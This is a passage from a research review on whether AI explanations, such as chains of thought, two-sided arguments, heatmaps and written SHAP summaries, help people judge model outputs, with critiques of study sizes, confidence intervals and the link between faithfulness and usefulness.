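In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full chain of thought raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as when people saw arguments for and against the answer. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

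The one-sided argument fits their conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points. But with 100 judgements of wrong answers per condition, differences of up to about 14 points could be due to chance, including the 7-point drop with two-sided arguments.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer in 83% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the chain of thought, which DeepSeek R1 had produced before answering, helpful in only 57%. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted a larger share of the answers (87%, compared with 36% when they didn't) but judged a smaller share correctly (56%, compared with 67%).

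Two-sided arguments have a precedent in a NAACL 2024 paper by Si and colleagues, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. As its title suggests, one-sided explanations can help people on average but mislead them when the model is wrong. Arguing both sides is meant to counter this.

Reasoning traces did worse in a larger study, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), in which 559 people solved ten problems in the style of the American law school entrance test. Summaries of a model's reasoning raised trust but not performance. Full traces from an open-weight model, shown before the answer, lowered performance compared with the answer alone. Participants in all conditions substantially overestimated how well they had done.

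Palod and colleagues' participants only had to accept or reject an answer, while those in the larger study had to solve the problem. A long trace could provide clues for the first task but get in the way of the second. The larger study is more reliable, at least as evidence about people solving a problem with a model's help, because it had more participants and its plan was registered in advance.

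### Why the results differ

Access to evidence probably explains much of the variation in results, and explanations may do less harm when they are easy to check. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made their 308 participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, although participants followed a link only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues found no general increase in reliance, perhaps because everyone in their study could open the evidence with one click.

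How much people can check depends on the task. Participants can look for the relevant clause in a contract, but an author's style gives them nothing so definite to find. Bao and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that people stop examining explanations when checking them takes more effort than doing the task itself. This would fit the poor results when people saw two explanations at once. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found no evidence that combining features with examples improved reliance.

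Whether an explanation helps also depends on what people already know. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly without an explanation and 62% with two-sided arguments. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly without an explanation and 57% with two-sided arguments. The groups are small, but the pattern is plausible, because someone who already knows the answer has little to gain from an argument against it.

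The effect of explanations may also depend on personality. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when a model was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't particularly enjoy demanding thinking, but increased it among those who do. An average over both groups could hide these opposite effects.

The studies also differ in how often the model was wrong. It erred in about a tenth of the contract test set, but in half the cases in the studies by Bao, Warren and Palod and their colleagues. Including more errors makes over-reliance easier to measure but gives a misleading picture of overall benefit. If the model in Palod and colleagues' study had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged 72% of answers correctly with chains of thought and 66% with two-sided arguments, compared with 90% if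 they had accepted every answer. People would probably trust a better model more, so evaluators need a realistic error rate to predict the effect in real use.

Finally, a few positive results come from outside language tasks. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judging the fat content of food were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with the model's recommendations alone, but the group without explanations had only 19 people. No study has varied the task, the evidence and the participants' knowledge one at a time, so these reasons for the differences remain partly guesswork.

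### What a null result can show

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that explanations had no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. The range of effects that fit the data helps to tell which. In Warren and colleagues' study, people relied on wrong verdicts 4.0 percentage points more often with verdict explanations than without them. With 276 decisions in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +12 points, and it would be wider if it accounted for similarities between decisions by the same person. A very large increase in over-reliance is therefore unlikely, but one large enough to matter to a fact-checking organisation is still possible. The study's planned size was enough to reliably detect only medium or larger effects.

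*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice that combines several kinds of input, such as text and images. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the advice was a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when it was broken down by type of input. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. Given the confidence interval for that difference, the rate with explanations could be anywhere from about 32% to about 44%. The small overall gain in appropriate reliance is therefore not evidence that people got better at recognising bad advice.

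A null result also applies only to the explanations in the study. Highlights from Flan-T5-3B may fail to improve decisions because they are unfaithful, because they are faithful but hard to use, or because the reader doesn't need them. Separating these causes requires experiments that control how correct the explanations are.

Measuring over-reliance properly takes many more participants than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 60% to 50%, an evaluator needs about 384 cases per group in which the person was right at first and the model was wrong. Only 10 of the 100 claims in the contract example are such cases, so each group would have to judge about 3,840 claims, which takes 384 people at ten claims each.

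Raising the model's error rate to one half would reduce the number of people needed. If people's first answers were right on half of those errors, each person would supply 2.5 usable cases out of ten, and about 154 people per group would be enough. Both figures assume that each person's decisions are independent, so the real numbers would be higher. Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each condition, Bao and colleagues about 24, and Warren and colleagues about 70.

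## Whether a good score on one test predicts a good score on another

A removal test on the film-review classifier takes minutes, while a decision study large enough to measure over-reliance needs hundreds of people. Evaluators would therefore like the removal test's score to predict the decision study's result. Checking whether it does requires studies that measure two qualities of the same explanations. Most of these studies come from outside the ACL venues, and several use images or numbers instead of text.

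A good score on one test may not predict a good score on another. Faithfulness tests often disagree with each other, and in ConSim, a method that scored well on standard metrics was less useful to simulators.

Even two automated prediction tests may give different results. Hong and Roth repeated their comparison of explanation types with a different procedure. They trained a small student model to imitate another model's answers, with or without that model's explanations in the training data, and measured how much the explanations improved the imitation. Chains of thought helped both the student and the original simulator, GPT-5-mini. For attributions written out as sentences, the gains on the two tests had weak or negative correlations. Each correlation was computed from only about six values, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the method of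 Sun and colleagues, who compared highlighted words, pairs and phrases by using a trained simulator's gains to approximate how useful each would be to people.

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2023) tested whether measures that don't require a study with people predict how useful explanations are to people. An explanation counted as useful if it corrected the majority answer of five people, which happened with 18% of explanations on StrategyQA and 15% on OpenBookQA. Neither the correctness of the model's own answer nor the explanation's similarity to a human-written one had much association with usefulness (0.02 to 0.06, where 1 is the maximum). The association with correctness was measured with Theil's U, which tends to be low. For example, a correlation of 0.2 between two evenly split yes-or-no variables gives a U of only about 0.03. A modest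 link is therefore possible, but not one strong enough to replace a study with people.

Whether an explanation helped another language model answer related questions was a better predictor. Training a model on this score gave 2% more useful explanations and 4% fewer misleading ones.

### How much faithfulness helps people predict a model

Earlier studies of faithfulness and human understanding mostly compared different explanation methods on images and found no clear link, but the methods also differed in appearance and complexity. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling how correct each explanation was.

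Their 200 participants saw random-looking curves of 200 points, each containing a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B). A simulated classifier always followed this rule, so the correct explanation was known. A heatmap marked the region that supposedly decided the classification but didn't show which class to choose, which prevented label leakage. In one group, the heatmap covered the right region. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the region by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback and then 20 more without it.

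| Correctness of the heatmap | Accuracy on the last 20 curves | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The result at 85% correctness is inconclusive because the confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

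The data fit a steady decline to chance as well as they fit the threshold Baer and colleagues suggest, below which further errors in the explanation make no difference. Participants' accuracy fell fairly steadily down to the 70% level, by 6.6 points and then 8.1. At that level it was only 4.4 points above guessing, so it could not fall much further.

A large difference in faithfulness is probably worth taking seriously, but a small one may not matter to readers. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee understanding. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the classes, while many others stayed near chance. Asking participants whether they understood would not have reliably revealed the difference. At 70% correctness, 40% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness.

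The finding that people struggle to learn a model's rule from explanations that point to the wrong place should carry over to language. The percentages probably don't, partly because they measure overlap with a known region, and a comprehensiveness score of 0.55 has no equivalent on that scale. Also, every heatmap in a group was wrong by the same amount, whereas an attribution method might highlight the right word in most reviews and miss it completely in the rest.

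Most importantly, readers already know what words mean, so they can often guess the label of a film review without an explanation. Faithfulness may therefore matter less when the classifier behaves sensibly than when it responds only to the word "acting", because readers' knowledge then leads them to the wrong prediction. The study could not test this, since its simulated classifier was never wrong. Baer and colleagues propose varying separately whether the model is correct and whether the explanation is correct.

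### Well-written explanations as a cue to trust

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether highly rated text helps with a task. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and SHAP scored the inputs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned the scores into explanations of up to 200 words. In an earlier study, explanations produced this way received 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

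The same two language models also acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements in five experiments. No people took part. In the comparisons below, the readers always had the forecast, its inputs and the SHAP scores, with or without the written explanation. The odds ratio is the odds of a right answer with the explanation divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no effect.

| Task | Right without text | Right with text | Odds ratio |
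|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 |
| The same task, in an experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.26 |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 |
| Estimate the error after five worked examples, with or without text | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.2 |
| Recognise a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.32 |

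None of the first four differences is statistically significant, but they don't rule out a benefit. The interval for the fourth, for example, runs from 0.75 to 4.61.

The placebo was an explanation written for a different week. Readers were right 45.8% of the time with it. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.81 without text and 3.95 with the real explanation. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the increases are small and the one for the placebo narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.051).

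The result for corrupted data is stronger. Lukassen and colleagues changed the records of past consumption so that cold weeks looked low and warm weeks high. Readers spotted only half as many of the resulting unreliable forecasts with the explanation as without it. They describe this as a reduced ability to detect bad forecasts, but the last two rows suggest that the explanation simply made readers more willing to answer "reliable", without changing how well they could tell reliable forecasts from corrupted ones. The explanation multiplied the odds of a right answer by about three for reliable forecasts and divided them by about three for corrupted ones.

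People's ratings of explanations can also fail to predict how much the explanations help them understand. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), participants chose the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. They rated empty explanations as satisfying as actionable ones, but those who received actionable explanations did significantly better on objective measures of their understanding.

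### Explaining non-English texts in English

Companies often ask for English explanations of texts in other languages so that their staff can check them. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects plausibility and faithfulness. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, labelled texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, copied out the words that supported each label, and wrote an explanation. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking facts and detecting hate speech. Only the requested language of the explanation changed between conditions.

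Comprehensiveness here is the share of labels that changed when the evaluator masked the copied words. With English explanations, it fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, 19 of them significantly. But agreement with the words people had marked rose in 16 of the 24. When Qwen checked facts in Hindi, for example, comprehensiveness fell from 0.58 to 0.10, while agreement rose from 0.20 to 0.24. Label accuracy hardly changed. For hate speech, agreement rose in only half of the combinations, and in one Chinese example the model left out the slur that had decided its label.

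In this study, agreement with human marks was a reasonable substitute for plausibility, with a correlation of 0.67 with bilingual raters' judgements of how convincing the explanations were. It was a poor guide to faithfulness, because one often rose when the other fell.

The true size of the drop in faithfulness is less certain. Sufficiency, the share of labels that stayed the same when the model received only the copied words, rose in all 24 combinations, which is normally a good sign. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the drop and this rise together as evidence that the model copied out a neat summary instead of the words it relied on. But both changes would also occur if the request for English made labels less likely to change under any masking. Masking equal numbers of random words in both conditions would help separate these explanations.

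One example from Banerjee and colleagues does show a change in the copied words. A Hindi text says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella, and the task is to judge whether she used it because of the rain. Qwen's Hindi explanation included both the rain and the umbrella, and masking those words changed its label. Its English explanation included only the rain, and masking that did not change the label. The English explanation also agreed less with the human marks (0.50, compared with 0.67 for the Hindi one), so it did worse on both tests. The safest practice, which Banerjee and colleagues recommend, is to test explanations in the language of the input and treat English versions as summaries.

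### Whether an explanation must be faithful to be useful

If easily obtained scores don't reliably predict usefulness, evaluators can measure usefulness directly. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that evaluators should also test actionability, meaning how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest comparing people with and without explanations on accuracy, calibration, time, workload and harmful rejections of the model's advice. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because an accurate account of a model may be too technical for the person who has to act. They still treat faithfulness as a precondition for everything else, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

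They also advise people to treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, not as accounts of the model's reasoning, which fits poorly with this condition. A model might list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's records, whether or not it influenced the model.

The opposing view is that an explanation is useful if it measurably improves people's decisions, wherever it came from. Joshi and colleagues define usefulness this way, counting only corrected answers. One of their useful explanations concerned whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. People reached the right answer, "yes", even though the date for the movement was more than two centuries too early. The same explanation would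 mislead them about whether someone who died in 1800 could have read those works.

Each view is partly right, as an example of a model error shows. Suppose the film-review classifier responds only to the word "acting" and labels "The acting is dreadful" as positive. A faithful explanation would name that word, so a reader would reject the label and a developer would know what to fix. An unfaithful explanation that the reviewer is being ironic might persuade the reader to accept the label, which is the danger Herrewijnen and colleagues are concerned about.

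Now suppose a second model, with no access to the classifier, writes arguments for and against the label. The argument against it points out that "dreadful" is a criticism, and the reader correctly rejects the label. Neither argument is faithful, but the decision is sound because the reader can check it against the review. The developer still doesn't know what to repair. People therefore need a faithful explanation when their actions depend on how the model works, but not when they are judging an output they can check another way.

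The study by Palod and colleagues partly supports this. A different model wrote the two-sided arguments used in the study. On problems they thought they could solve with more time, participants judged 64% of answers correctly with these arguments and 47% with the answer alone.

As in the contract example, an overall gain in correct decisions can hide harm. If 5% of the electricity forecasts came from corrupted data, readers would judge 94.1% of all forecasts correctly with the text and 91.8% without it, even though the text halved the number of corrupted forecasts they caught. The text would appear to help if fewer than about 18% of forecasts were corrupted. The averages in the study by Mayne and colleagues also hid harm, since Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a Normalized Simulatability Gain of −30% on moral dilemmas.

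The texts accurately described the SHAP scores, so requiring faithfulness would not have prevented the problem with the forecasts. An evaluator could detect the problem only by including corrupted data in the test and reporting the results for those forecasts separately.
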